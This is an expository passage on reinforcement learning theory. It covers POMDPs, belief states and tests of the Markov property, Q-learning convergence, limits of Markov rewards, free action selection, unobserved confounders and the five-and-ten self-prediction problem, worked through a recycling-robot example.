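Failing to distinguish two states lowers the return by 18 here, and would lower it by 1,800 if the rewards were 100 and −100. The coin flip also does better than both deterministic policies, so the theorem that some deterministic stationary policy is always best doesn't hold when the policy depends on observations instead of states.

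The agent can fix this by remembering only its last action. Action A always takes it to room a and action B always takes it to room b, so the last action is a sufficient state. The agent can then alternate correctly from the second step on.

The example also shows why the definition of the Markov property includes the reward. Both rooms always give the same observation, so the past doesn't help predict the next observation, but it does help predict the next reward.

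### Hidden states and beliefs

When the agent can't observe everything that matters, the usual model is a POMDP. It extends an MDP with a set of possible observations and a function O(o | s′, a), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The hidden states still have the Markov property, but the observations generally do not.

The agent can deal with this by keeping a belief state b, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. After it takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

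b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

The sum is the probability of s′ before the agent takes the observation into account. The factor O raises the probability of states in which the observation was likely, and the divisor makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the observation, so the belief is a Markov state. This turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. Researchers have used belief states to model animals as well as robots.

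Suppose the recycling robot's battery gauge breaks. The robot can't tell a high battery from a low one, but it does notice when the battery runs flat. Since it doesn't know which state it is in, we let it choose any of the three actions at every step. Let b be its belief that the battery is low. Only a low battery can run flat, with probability 0.4, so a search passes without trouble with probability 1 − 0.4b. The probability that a search passes without trouble and leaves the battery low is 0.1(1 − b) + 0.6b. Dividing the second by the first gives the new belief after a search without a flat battery:

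b′ = (0.1 + 0.5b) / (1 − 0.4b).

If the battery starts high, the believed probability that it is low rises from 0 to 0.10, 0.156 and 0.19 over successive searches, and tends to 0.25. It rises no further because each search that doesn't run the battery flat is some evidence that the battery was high. When the battery runs flat, the probability returns to 0, since the rescue restores a high battery.

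The best policy for this robot is to search at every step. That policy is worth 16.73 from a high battery and 13.09 from a low one, so its expected value is 16.73 − 3.64b, where b is the robot's belief that the battery is low. Recharging first and then searching is worth 0.9 × 16.73, or 15.05, which is better only if b is above 0.46, and b never exceeds 0.25. Waiting would be better only if searching were worth less than 10, and it is always worth at least 13.09.

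A robot with no memory can search at every step, so this robot gains nothing by tracking its belief. With a working gauge it would earn 18.35, which is 1.62 more than it earns without one, and memory can't recover any of that difference. In the two rooms, by contrast, memory completely replaced the missing sensor because the last action determined where the agent was.

Memory becomes useful to the robot if the penalty for a flat battery rises from 3 to 20. Without a working gauge, the best plan is then to search twice, recharge and start again, unless the battery runs flat earlier. This plan is worth 11.23, compared with 10 for always waiting and 5.60 for always searching. A working gauge would raise the value to 18.35.

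The accuracy of a belief also depends on the accuracy of the model used to compute it. Suppose the battery has aged, so that a search from a high battery leaves it low with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. The correct belief would then tend to 0.75, but a robot still using 0.1 would settle at 0.25. Singh and colleagues object to methods that estimate the hidden state for a similar reason. These methods usually assume that the number of hidden states is known in advance, and they can need a lot of data and computation.

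### How hard POMDPs are to solve

Algorithms can solve a finite MDP in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but POMDPs are much harder. For a fixed number of steps, the value of each plan is a straight line in b, as 16.73 − 3.64b was for endless searching, and the best value at each belief is the highest of these lines. But a plan must specify an action after every possible series of observations, so with three actions and two observations there are 27 plans for two steps, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Practical methods discard most of the plans or consider only some of the beliefs.

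With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. An algorithm can determine whether some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, but its running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

Considering only memoryless policies doesn't make the search for the best one easy either. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm always solves it in polynomial time. The paper adds that memoryless policies can still perform fairly well in many partially observable problems, as "always search" did for the robot.

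### Testing the property on data

Data can refute the claim that a state has the Markov property. For the robot with a working two-level gauge, we could collect all searches that began with a low battery and separate those where the battery had just dropped to low from those where it had already been low a step earlier. If the battery ran flat in 20% of the searches where it had just dropped and 50% of the others, the level on the gauge would not be a sufficient state. The modeller could add the number of searches since the battery became low to the state and repeat the test.

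This method needs many visits to exactly the same state, which is impossible when the state consists of continuous measurements. In that case, statisticians check whether past measurements improve a prediction made from the present ones. The test in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* does not assume a particular form for the probabilities and has theoretical guarantees, but it gives only a yes-or-no result.

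Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a graded measure, the Markov Violation Score. It relies on partial correlations, which measure how closely two variables follow a straight line after one allows for the effect of others. For every pair of the N variables in the observation, and every delay k of at least two steps, the method estimates the partial correlation c between one variable now and the other k steps ago. It also computes a p-value p, the probability of so strong a correlation if there were no real link. The score is

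Σ (k − 1) |c| (−ln p) / (N² Σ (k − 1)),

where the sum on top runs over all pairs and delays but counts only links with a p-value below a threshold, such as 0.05. A score of 0 means that the method found no link across two or more steps. Links over longer delays count for more.

Mysore trained agents on three simulated control tasks, including CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. With complete observations the scores were close to 0. Hiding the pole's angle or its angular velocity raised the score and sharply lowered the reward, while hiding the cart's position made little difference. When Mysore added fresh random noise to the observations at every step, the reward often fell but the score stayed near 0.

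The score probably failed in that last case. If each reading contains independent noise, the average of several readings is usually more informative than the latest one, so earlier readings do help with prediction. The method may have missed the links because they were too weak or not linear.

A second version, by Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, compares predictions directly. First, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the present observation and action. Two linear models then try to predict the forest's errors. One uses only the present observation and action, and the other also uses those of the two previous steps. If their mean squared errors on new data are E₁ and E₂, the score is

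(E₁ − E₂) / E₁,

with negative results counted as 0. A score of 0.42 means that the past removed 42% of the remaining error.

Mysore tested this score on 16 combinations of a task and a learning algorithm, with ten runs of each combination at each of six noise levels, or 960 runs in total. The noise at each step was α times the previous noise plus a new random amount, so a higher α made the noise more persistent. The score rose with α in seven combinations, fell in eight and showed no clear trend in one. Mysore counts the eight as failures and attributes them to the random forest, which in simple tasks may learn the pattern of the noise and leave none for the second stage to detect.

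The paper's own comparison casts doubt on this explanation. A purely linear measure that uses no forest also tended to fall in all eight of those combinations. It rose in only three of the 16, and the partial-correlation method's score rose in none.

It is also possible that some of the eight falling scores were accurate and that the mistake was assuming a higher α means a larger violation. Suppose a sensor measures a fixed quantity with variance 1, and the fresh part of the noise also has variance 1. When α = 0, the best linear prediction of the next reading from the last two has an error 11% smaller than the best prediction from the last one alone. When α = 0.9, the improvement is less than 0.01%, because the latest reading already contains most of the noise that will affect the next one. By this measure, the violation shrinks as α grows.

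Mysore also trained agents with the noise present from the start. Between α = 0 and α = 0.9, the reward fell significantly in 13 of the 16 combinations, and in one version of CartPole it fell from 500 to 53. But raising α also increases the variance of the noise, which is about 5.3 times as large at α = 0.9 as at α = 0, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from violating the Markov property. Mysore acknowledges this problem.

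The best evidence for the score comes from a simpler experiment, in which Mysore hid both velocities in CartPole. The score for a trained agent rose from 0 to 0.42, and the agent's reward was 43 out of 500. An agent that also received the two previous observations earned the full 500, presumably because it could work out the velocities from successive positions. The experiment covers a single task with five training runs per setting, but it shows how a modeller could use the score to decide whether an agent needs memory.

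The score depends on how the agent behaves during data collection. With the velocities hidden, an agent that acted at random scored only 0.002, although the same information was missing. A low score also can't prove that the Markov property holds, because this version of the score looks back only two steps and predicts only observations. It would not detect the problem with the two identical rooms, where the past matters only for the reward.

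### When Q-learning works without the property

An agent can sometimes learn the best policy from a state that fails these tests. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate q(s, a) for the action just taken part of the way towards

r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′),

the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The standard proofs that this process converges to the correct values assume an MDP.

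Majeed and Hutter found a weaker condition. Let Q*(h, a) be the value of taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on. If the modeller treats two histories as the same state, each action must have the same Q* value after both, though the probabilities of what happens next may differ. They prove that Q-learning converges to Q* if this condition holds, rewards are bounded, step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the learner keeps visiting every state and action.

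The condition is necessary because a table with one entry for each state and action can't hold two values for the same pair. It is sufficient because, although an update's target depends on the history, the update averaged over chance shrinks the largest error in the table by the same factor, γ, for every history. These errors are all measured against the same correct values, so updates that vary with the history still move the estimates towards the same answers.

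Their first example has four situations, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the agent sees only the second digit. From 10 the next digit is always 1, while from 00 it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the digit is not a Markov state. The rewards offset this difference so that 00 and 10 have the same value. With γ = 0.9, situation 10 gives no immediate reward and leads to a value of 5.26, so its own value is 4.74. Situation 00 gives an immediate reward of 0.24 and leads to an average value of 5, so its value is also 4.74. In simulations, Q-learning found the correct values. In a second example, where the probabilities depend on the entire history, Majeed and Hutter chose history-dependent rewards that cancel the effect in a similar way.

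Such exact cancellation must be rare outside constructed examples. It doesn't occur in the two rooms, because action A is worth 10 in room b and 8 in room a. If a Q-learner explores the rooms by choosing actions with a coin flip, each action earns 0 on average, so its value estimates for both actions converge to 0. If it then settles on one action, it earns −8 at best.

This outcome is consistent with Majeed and Hutter's theorem, which concerns convergence to the correct values. Q-learning can converge to other values under broader conditions. Singh and colleagues prove that with a fixed exploring policy, it settles on values that average over the hidden states, weighted by how often that policy visits them. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control Under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* gives a convergence theorem for general environments, under conditions on the process's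 long-run behaviour. A learner whose estimates have stopped changing may therefore still have a bad policy.

The weaker condition is more useful for choosing a state. A modeller may merge two situations that lead to different futures, as long as each action has the same value in both. But the modeller doesn't know these values before solving the problem. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, address this by having the program learn the map from histories to states together with the values, with a penalty for complexity. In practice the values will match only approximately. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, show that the loss from a non-Markov state is sometimes bounded, but they leave open whether Q-learning converges in the approximate case.

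### Goals that the present state cannot express

A state can be sufficient for predicting the environment and still leave out something the goal depends on. A Markov reward has the form r(s, a, s′), which ignores everything earlier, and some goals can't be expressed this way.

Suppose the recycling robot works on two floors. The office manager wants it to search on one floor and wait on the other, and doesn't mind which. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then searching and waiting must both be optimal on each floor. Searching on both floors is then optimal too, and so is waiting on both. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an abstract version of this task, in which the agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states.

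*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general rule that a set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward only if it can be described by listing the permitted actions in each state separately. Conversely, for any such list, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly the listed policies optimal. "Always go in the same direction" fails the rule because it links the choice in one state to the choice in another. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also fails as the only optimal policy, because if all three actions are permitted, playing one of them every time is optimal too.

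A reward can express more goals if the acceptable policies only have to rank above the others, without all being optimal. Suppose the manager objects only to waiting on both floors. No reward can make exactly the other three policies optimal, but if searching earns slightly more than waiting on each floor, all three rank above the forbidden one. Abel and colleagues consider both requirements. They sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists.

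A reward function can express the manager's goal if the state also records what the robot last did on the other floor. The reward can then be 1 when the two choices differ and 0 when they match. This extra information may not help predict cans or battery levels, in which case a test of the Markov property on those variables would not have suggested adding it.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including lotteries in which chance decides which history occurs. The preferences must satisfy the five axioms that Abel and colleagues refer to in their discussion of the third dogma:

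- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

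The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that some function u assigns each history a value such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. We could then define each step's reward as the amount by which the step raises u. But that reward may depend on the entire history, so it has the same drawback as using the history as the state.

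The fifth axiom removes this dependence. If h is the history that follows step t, it allows us to write

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) depends on the step alone. The discount γ(t) may vary from step to step, so even someone who satisfies all five axioms may need a more general model than an MDP with a single γ. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) had reached a similar result from the condition that preferences are memoryless, which means that adding the same first step to two histories never changes which is better.

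The manager's preferences violate this condition. The manager prefers the robot to wait upstairs if it has searched downstairs, and to search upstairs if it has waited downstairs. The first step reverses the ranking of what follows, but multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can't change its sign.

Some attitudes to risk violate the fifth axiom in the same way. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and can then choose to receive 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the objective is the average minus more than twice the variance, the second policy is better, but it requires the agent to remember the first reward. Adding that reward to the state solves the problem.

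Adding to the state doesn't help when a goal violates one of the first four axioms. Suppose the manager wants as many cans as possible, on the condition that the expected number of rescues is at most one. Plan A brings 10 cans with one rescue, and plan B brings 20 cans with two, so the manager has to choose A. Now suppose a coin decides whether the robot carries out the plan or stays switched off all day. Plan A then brings an expected 5 cans and half a rescue, and plan B brings an expected 10 cans and one rescue. Both meet the condition, so the manager chooses B. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can express the goal, however much history the state contains.

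## Listing the actions and asking whether the agent can choose them freely

After choosing the states, the modeller lists the actions that the agent can take in each one. The modeller also has to check the three conditions of free action selection: that the listed actions are available, that the agent's chosen action is the one carried out, and that the choice doesn't depend on hidden causes of the outcome. These need separate checks because any one can fail while the others hold.

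### Which actions are available

A mistake in the list of actions can change our judgment of the recycling robot. A modeller who leaves out recharging will conclude that the robot can earn at most 16.73 starting with a high battery, when it can earn 18.35. If the robot has no charger but the list includes recharging, the modeller will blame the robot for never recharging.

A record of behaviour shows that an action is available if the agent takes it, but an action that never appears may be either unavailable or just never chosen. An optimal robot never waits with a low battery, and neither does a robot that is unable to wait. We can tell them apart by raising the reward for waiting. If waiting with a low battery earned 2 instead of 1, waiting forever would be worth 20, and an optimal robot would start to wait once it had learned about the change. A robot that still never waits probably can't,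 or doesn't know that it can.

### Policies that take too much computation

The theory also assumes that the agent can adopt any policy made up of the listed actions. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) points out that this may be false for an agent that can process only limited information. The assumption is harmless when there are six policies to compare, but no backgammon player can work out the best move in each of 10²⁰ positions.

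Their model charges the agent for deliberating. The agent starts with a default policy ρ(a | s), which describes what it would do without thinking, and pays for moving away from it. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − (1/α) Σₐ π(a | s) log( π(a | s) / ρ(a | s) ).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when π equals ρ. The number α describes the agent's resources, and a larger α means a smaller penalty for deliberation. Under the best policy, π(a | s) is proportional to ρ(a | s) multiplied by e raised to the power αQ(s, a). When there are many steps, the penalty applies at each one, and Q includes the discounted penalties still to come. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the resulting version of Bellman's equation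 has exactly one solution, which value iteration finds.

Suppose the recycling robot's default is to pick among its available actions with equal probability. The model then gives these results:

| α | Probability of searching when high | Probability of recharging when low | Expected discounted reward from a high battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 14.07 |
| 1 | 69% | 56% | 15.71 |
| 5 | 98% | 97% | 18.21 |
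| no limit | 100% | 100% | 18.35 |

The rewards in the last column do not include the penalty for deliberation, which for α = 1 is 0.80 and reduces the reward to 14.91. The robot with α = 1 recharges only a little more than half the time when its battery is low. An observer who assumed that it could adopt any policy would conclude that it makes many mistakes, but in this model its policy is the best it can do given the penalty.

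The penalty measures how far the agent's policy is from its default, not how much time or energy a calculation takes. A robot that recharges by default incurs no penalty for recharging, however complicated the reasons for it. The model can also fit any policy, because every policy is optimal for an agent with α = 0 and that same policy as its default. The modeller therefore needs separate evidence about the default, perhaps from how the agent behaves when it has to respond instantly.

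### Actions that the agent does not carry out as chosen

An agent can pick an available action and end up doing something else. Its motor may slip, or, in an animal, an innate response may override the choice. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, define a modified-action MDP for such cases. It adds to the usual parts of an MDP a function

P_A(a | π, s),

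the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s). Limits on the available actions are a special case, in which P_A is 0 for the forbidden actions and the probabilities of the others increase in proportion until they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot's docking arm has worn out, so that half of its recharge commands turn into searches. If the robot searches when its battery is high and gives the recharge command when it is low, then

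V(low) = 0.5 × 0.9 V(high) + 0.5 × 0.9 (0.6 V(low) + 0.4 V(high)),

because a search with a low battery earns nothing on average. This makes V(low) about 0.863 V(high). Substituting it into the equation for a high battery gives V(high) = 17.80, down from 18.35, and V(low) = 15.37, down from 16.51. The best policy doesn't change. Waiting once with a low battery would be worth 14.83 and searching 14.71. In fact, the recharge command stays the best choice however often it fails, provided it sometimes works, because the worst it can do is start the search that the robot could have chosen anyway.

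The fault matters more when a failed command is expensive. If a rescue costs 50 instead of 3, the best policy for a robot with a sound arm is unchanged, since that robot never searches with a low battery. With the worn arm, the best policy is to search when the battery is high and wait when it is low. Whether a learning robot finds this policy depends on its algorithm. Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms, all of which see the action that the agent really carried out:

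- Q-learning updates its estimate for the executed action, using the value of the best next action. When a recharge command turns into a search, the algorithm records a search. It therefore learns the correct values for a robot with a sound arm.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the value of a next action drawn from the policy, even if the agent then does something else. It ends up with the same values as Q-learning.
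- Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the next action that the agent really carries out. It takes future faults into account but ignores the fault that may affect the present command.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most in total, so they take every fault into account.

Langlois and Everitt prove these results for the first three algorithms on condition that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and for empirical Sarsa also on condition that its equations have a solution, which they don't always have. Applied to the robot with the worn arm and the expensive rescue, the results look like this:

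| Algorithm | When high | When low | Value with a high battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | search | recharge | 7.49 |
| Empirical Sarsa | wait | recharge | 10.00 |
| Evolution strategies, if they find the best policy | search | wait | 15.26 |

Empirical Sarsa learns that a low battery leads to disasters and avoids running low by never searching. But if the battery does run low, the algorithm still gives the recharge command, because it rates recharging by what happens when it works.

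The algorithms divide the same way when an action damages the agent itself. Langlois and Everitt trained the four algorithms in a grid with a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earned a small reward but made most later actions random. After 100 million steps, agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa headed for the whisky, and those trained with empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies moved away from it. Leike and colleagues, who designed the task, had argued that Q-learning ignores such damage because it learns about a policy other than the one it is following. That can't be the whole explanation, because virtual Sarsa learns about the policy it is following and its agents also head for the whisky.

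A simple remedy for a worn arm is to have the learning program record the command instead of the executed action, so that the fault becomes part of the transition function. "Recharge" then recharges the battery half the time and starts a search the other half, and Q-learning finds the policy worth 15.26. This works only if the fault depends on nothing but the state and the command. To check for a fault, a modeller can record both the command and the executed action and count how often they differ in each state.

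### When the choice and the outcome share a cause

The third condition concerns what leads the agent to its choice. An action in an MDP is an intervention in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who describes a system by a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from other variables and hidden factors. An intervention, written do(x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The transition function should describe what follows such an intervention, whereas a record of past behaviour shows what followed when the agent happened to take the action. What follows can differ between the two cases if a hidden factor influences both the choice and the outcome.

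Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate the difference with a dishonest casino that has two slot machines. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines blink half the time. The casino has discovered that these two facts together determine which machine a gambler wants to play, though the gamblers don't know this. Its machines can detect drunkenness, and it sets the chance of winning as follows:

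| Situation | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine the gambler wants to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| Sober, blinking | 50% | 10% | 2 |
| Drunk, no blinking | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Drunk, blinking | 20% | 40% | 1 |

All four situations are equally likely. Gamblers who choose machine 1 are either sober with no blinking or drunk with blinking, so they win 10% or 20% of the time, for an average of 15%. Those who choose machine 2 also win 15% of the time.

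The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. To check this, inspectors send gamblers to machines at random. Machine 1 then pays out with probability (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4, or 30%, and so does machine 2. The casino passes the inspection even though its machines pay ordinary customers 15% of the time.

Neither set of figures gives a gambler any reason to prefer one machine. But gamblers who want to play machine 1 would win 50% or 40% of the time on machine 2, an average of 45%. Those who want to play machine 2 would also win 45% of the time on machine 1. So a gambler's best strategy is to notice which machine they want to play and play the other. Even a strategy that uses the blinking and the gambler's drunkenness directly does no better. The inspectors' 30% is the average of 15% and 45%, because random assignment matches the gambler's inclination half the time.

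*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) associates three kinds of question with seeing, doing and imagining. In its gambling example, we see gamblers win 15% of the time when they choose their own machines. If we assign the machines, they win 30% of the time. The imagined case is that gamblers who are about to play one machine play the other instead, and they would then win 45% of the time.

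An experimenter can answer that question from data by stopping people just before they act, recording what they were about to do, and then assigning an action at random. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated learners in the casino for 1,000 rounds at a time and measured regret, the winnings lost compared with always playing the better machine. A standard algorithm, Thompson sampling, had an average regret of about 150, no better than random play. When the inclination was added to the state as an extra observation, the same algorithm's regret fell to 11. A version that also started from the record of ordinary gamblers had a regret of about 1.

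In a second set of payouts, machine 1 looks better in the record, but machine 2 does better in the experiment. People who choose machine 1 win 40% of the time, and people who choose machine 2 win 15% of the time. Under random assignment, machine 1 wins 35% of the time and machine 2 wins 37.5%. Going against the inclination is again the best strategy and wins 45% of the time.

This remedy requires that hidden factors affect the final decision only through the inclination. A computer program that applies a rule to the inclination meets this requirement, but a drunk gambler who tries to correct his first impulse may not, because alcohol could affect the correction too.

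### Hidden causes in a sequence of decisions

*Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2016) extends the problem to decisions that also affect future states. In its example, a physician sees a patient regularly, measures a hormone level and decides whether to give a drug. The patient's mood and wealth influence both the physician's decision and the patient's health, but the hospital doesn't record them. In a simulation, standard learning algorithms did no better than giving the drug at random, and the physician did worse.

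The hidden factors in this model do not carry over from one visit to the next, so given the hormone level and the treatment, earlier visits add nothing to a prediction. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the Markov property holds. A modeller could therefore run every test of the state on the hospital's data, find no problem, and still misestimate the drug's effect. The Markov property also distinguishes this problem from a POMDP, whose observations generally lack it.

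The best policy that uses both the hormone level and the physician's inclination does at least as well as the best policy that uses only the hormone level, because a policy can ignore the inclination. In *Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim apply this to a computer that treats the physician's decision as a suggestion. If the hidden factors affect only the decision and its results, the hormone level and the suggestion together form a Markov state, and ordinary MDP algorithms work. If a hidden factor also affects the present hormone level, the history can help interpret the suggestion, and the computer needs POMDP methods. The suggestion adds nothing if the computer can observe all the hidden factors.

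The caretaker who sends the recycling robot out after lunch is a more benign version of the physician. Suppose half the hours are busy and half are quiet, and a search earns 2 in a busy hour and 0.5 in a quiet one. The caretaker can see the cans and sends the robot out only in busy hours, so the recorded average is 2 per search. Leaving the battery aside, a robot that always searched would average 1.25 per hour. It would average 1.5 if it searched only when the caretaker would have sent it and otherwise waited for a reward of 1, so in this case following the caretaker's inclination is better than opposing it.

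To check for such hidden causes, a modeller can let the agent act as it likes some of the time and assign its actions at random the rest of the time. If the same action in the same state has different average results when the agent chooses it than when it is assigned, the choice and the outcome probably share a cause that the state leaves out. Equal averages are weaker evidence that there is no such cause, because the effects of several hidden causes may cancel out.

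### Whether a deterministic agent has options

The agent's choice can still have causes. A low battery causes the robot to recharge and also affects what happens next, but this isn't a problem because the battery level is part of the state. The condition rules out only causes of the choice that the model omits and that also affect the outcome other than through the action.

In an MDP, a deterministic robot can have a choice between waiting and recharging even if we can tell from its program that it will recharge when the battery is low. Having the choice means that if the program's output were "wait", the robot would wait, earn 1 and still have a low battery. This is a claim about the environment and the robot's body, so we can test it by changing the output, even if the program never produces "wait" by itself.

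*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the claim that a free agent's action can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its state and even if the agent uses no randomness. The claim is false for an agent with a deterministic policy in an MDP, because the policy and the state together determine the action. It looks more plausible when the agent learns of the prediction. A robot could read a forecast of its next action and do the opposite, so no forecast it read could be correct. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the predictor of such an agent is either inaccurate or silent. Someone who knew the robot's program could still predict the action correctly if they kept the prediction secret.

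### Whether an agent can predict its own choice

Philosophers have also asked whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own actions while deciding between them. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that it should not, a view that Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One of their arguments uses the idea, common in philosophy, that the odds at which someone would bet on something measure how strongly they believe it. Suppose the recycling robot has a low battery, and we offer it a bet that costs 9 and pays 10 if it waits at this step. Without the bet, waiting once is worth 15.86 and recharging is worth 16.51. Taking the bet and waiting is worth 15.86 + 1 = 16.86, so the robot should do that. If the bet instead costs 0.90 and pays 1, the odds are the same, but taking it and waiting is worth only 15.96, so the robot should refuse the bet and recharge. Because the robot's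 willingness to bet depends on the size of the bet as well as the odds, it doesn't measure how strongly the robot believes it will wait.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) gives a different argument based on bets. If a bet pays 10 when the robot recharges, the robot should be willing to pay up to 10 for it, because it can make sure of winning. If its betting odds show its beliefs, it is certain that it will recharge. But Levi holds that an action counts as an option only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility. Recharging would therefore be the robot's only option, and every rational agent with a single best action would likewise have only one. Rules of rational choice would never exclude anything, because inferior actions would already not count as options. To avoid this result, Levi denies that deliberating agents should assign such probabilities to their options.

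Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objected that an agent's readiness to bet on an action and also perform it does not reveal how she would bet on the action alone. If she doubts that she will go through with the action, she may sensibly refuse a bet on it alone. Levi replies that she would then not be in control of the action, and so would not be deliberating about it. This reply keeps the argument consistent but limits it to agents who have no doubts about their own follow-through. The argument also still assumes a link between betting and belief. Levi accepts this, and grants that an agent could hold probabilities for its options that are unconnected with its bets, but says they would be a "useless epiphenomenon".

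A natural response is that bets are a poor way to measure these beliefs, because a bet on one's own action gives one a reason to take that action. That would be a reason to distrust the measurement, but not to conclude that there is no belief to measure. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the main arguments for the thesis, including those from betting, and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own options. In Vavova's summary, he holds that the thesis conflicts with mainstream commitments in epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences.

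The mathematics of an MDP gives some support to both sides. The Bellman optimality equation does not include the probability that the agent will take a given action now, which fits Spohn's point that such a probability is of no use in making the choice. But to value a state under a fixed policy, the agent needs the probabilities of its own future actions, and an agent that predicts how it will behave after drinking whisky has a good reason not to drink it. Levi can accept this, because his thesis covers only the options that the agent is deliberating about now. An outside observer can also assign probabilities to the agent's present action. Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that the dispute is largely terminological or relative to a model. This seems right for MDPs, since the agent's calculation and the observer's description use different equations.

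### The five-and-ten problem

Self-prediction causes more serious trouble for an agent that must work out the consequences of its actions by reasoning about a world that includes itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of its world, under which it gets whichever bill it takes.

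The program looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If it doesn't find one in the time available, it takes the $10. This seems safe, but with enough time to search, the agent takes the $5. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".
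2. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
3. P is then true. The agent took the $5 and got $5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent did not take the $10.
4. The agent's logic can reproduce these steps, so it can prove that if P has a proof, P is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that whenever a logic of this kind can prove that about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
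5. P therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent avoids the $10 because of a prediction that it never gets to test. Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty, because conditioning on an action to calculate its expected result requires dividing by the action's probability. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, it has to divide 0 by 0.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* approaches the problem through the logic.

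This 2024 paper shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences about themselves. Löb's theorem follows from three common principles: agents know what follows from what they know, if they know something they know that they know it, and they know everything the logic can prove. If the logic also assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, the theorem implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this. A logic without Löb's theorem would block step 4, but the agent would still need a way to work out what would happen if it did something it knows it won't do.

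Another idea is to make the agent slightly uncertain about its own action. Demski and Garrabrant reply with the example of an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and the damage would also make it do many other harmful things. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out badly, so it goes left. As in the casino example, the action and the bad outcome have a common cause, which here is the damage. The agent has learned that going right accompanies bad outcomes, but not whether it would cause them.

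An intervention would give the correct answer in both cases. If we replace the program's output with "take the $10" and leave the rest of the world unchanged, the agent gets $10. The recycling robot never faces the problem because its designer has already specified the result of each intervention. Its transition function gives the result of waiting with a low battery, whether or not the robot can prove that it will recharge. An agent that has to derive the transition function from a description of the whole world must first decide which part of that description to replace, and Demski and Garrabrant regard that decision as most of the difficulty.

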